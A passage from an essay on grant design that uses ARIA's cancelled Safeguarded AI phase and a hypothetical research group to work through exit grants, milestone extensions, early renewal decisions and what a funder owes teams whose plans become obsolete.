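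ARIA moved the £18 million to its work on software tools for mathematical modelling and proof, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan published in May 2026. This was more than the £14.2 million that ARIA had offered to the three to six teams it expected to build much of that software, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2025). ARIA still avoided a two-year commitment to work it no longer thought worth the price. The first phase cost it at most £1 million, about 5% of the planned total for both phases.

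Staging deserves only part of the credit. ARIA changed its mind because of new AI models, which it would also have seen if it had postponed the £18 million without paying teams to plan. The first phase was meant to produce better proposals and make the large grant less risky, but ARIA had little use for either after the cancellation.

ARIA paid for the funded teams' planning time, while anyone else preparing an application did so at their own expense. All of them lost the chance of £18 million, along with any outside pledges and job commitments that depended on it. A team could therefore do everything ARIA asked and still have no money for month five. ARIA's account of the decision doesn't name the funded teams or mention any help for them, so it is unclear whether any of them found other money for the organization they had planned.

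In 2026, ARIA also cancelled a planned second phase in another part of the programme, for projects that applied its methods to physical systems such as energy networks and supply chains. These teams had slightly softer terms. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, all first-phase projects would continue to their scheduled end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. It has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. In its current funding call, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA asks new teams to work in eight-week cycles, which should make it easier to notice when a plan is out of date.

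The items on a typical milestone list all concern the grantee, so the list can't reveal a change like the one that ended ARIA's competition. Reviewers should also ask whether they would fund the plan if a capable team first proposed it now. If they wouldn't, they need to discuss the plan with the founders, even those who have met every milestone.

### Exit grants and early decisions

An exit grant is a final payment a funder makes after deciding not to continue its support. It is paid in addition to the wind-down reserve and gives the founders time to find an alternative.

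The Howard Hughes Medical Institute generously gave investigators who lost its support two more years of funding. ARIA let its first-phase application projects finish, which is more modest because the teams only kept what they already had. DSIT's grant agreement provides only a notice period.

With a three-month reserve, the example organization has to give everyone notice as soon as the funder refuses further funding at the end of month 8. The founders can look for money during those three months, and a few funders decide within eight weeks, but the recruits will be looking for other jobs at the same time. An exit grant of $80,000 would pay the founders alone for months 12 and 13, giving them five months after the decision to find another funder.

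Whether an exit grant is good value depends on why the funder stopped. Suppose the chance that the organization is good has fallen to 10%, and that other funders would rescue it only if it is good. A rescue is worth $3.44 million, which is the $4 million of work minus the $560,000 needed to finish it. The exit grant pays for itself if it makes the rescue of a good organization about 23 percentage points more likely, which is a large effect to expect from two extra months. If the funder is leaving for its own reasons and the chance is still 40%, an increase of 6 points is enough. Exit grants therefore make most sense for groups that have done nothing wrong, such as the teams in ARIA's competition. Promising them in advance also reduces the temptation to exaggerate results before a gate.

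An organization that passes the gate faces a similar problem when the grant runs out. The founders of the example organization must submit their work by the end of month 13, only five months after the first decision, to allow for a two-month review before the renewal decision at the end of month 15. Paying $800,000 at the gate instead of $560,000 would move the renewal decision to the end of month 18 and give the founders eight months to work before submitting the next package.

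Some renewal decisions can be made before the scheduled date. Open Philanthropy increased MIRI's support sooner than planned after one very strong review. An early refusal also helps, because a founder who hears at the end of month 12 that the grant won't be renewed has six months of money left, rather than the three left at the end of month 15. The funder should put either answer in writing as soon as it has decided, because staff may leave while they wait, as some did at the biomedical labs whose payments were late.

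### Three outcomes for the example organization

**The group meets its milestones.** It has run the decisive test, and one expert recommends further funding. The funder pays the $560,000 promised in the agreement by the end of month 8, without reopening the terms. Paying less because the founders have found a second donor would punish them for reducing their dependence on one funder and make them slower to mention the next donor. After paying, the funder agrees with the founders on a test of the new plan and a date for the renewal decision.

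**The group misses a milestone for a good reason.** One founder was seriously ill for the whole of month 5, and the decisive test is a month late. Illness is about as likely in a good group as in a poor one, so the chance that the organization is good should stay close to 40%. The earlier estimate, that failing to run the test lowers this chance to 10%, was for ordinary failures. The officer checks that the test plan and the code from months 3 and 4 show steady work, then pays $80,000 and moves the decision to the end of month 9. The test stays the same, and the promise now covers the remaining $480,000.

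If the founders miss the new date without a fresh explanation, the chance does fall to 10%. The funder needs a chance of at least 12% to justify continuing, so it can stop. If the extension had been two months, the funder would need only 10%, and stopping and continuing would be equally good choices. If it had been three months, the funder would need only 8% and should pay. An extension should therefore be no longer than the time the founders lost.

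**The plan becomes obsolete.** In month 7, a large AI company releases a free detector that works on many models and outperforms the group's. The founders have met both conditions, so the funder owes them $560,000, but finishing the original plan would be nearly worthless. The funder could assure the founders that the money is safe and ask for a new plan by the end of month 10. A group that has met both conditions has a 75% chance of being good. If half of good groups can find a second idea as valuable as the first, the new plan has a little over a one-in-three chance of succeeding, well above the 14% needed.

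The founders may have no second idea, but they have a strong incentive to invent one if closing means losing their salaries at once. The agreement could let them close voluntarily, keep the reserve and an exit grant of $80,000, and return the rest. It should also specify what happens if they propose a new plan that the funder dislikes. One workable rule is that the funder must pay the second tranche, even if it dislikes the plan, when at least one of the two named experts supports it. If neither does, the founders receive the exit grant and the funder keeps the other $480,000.
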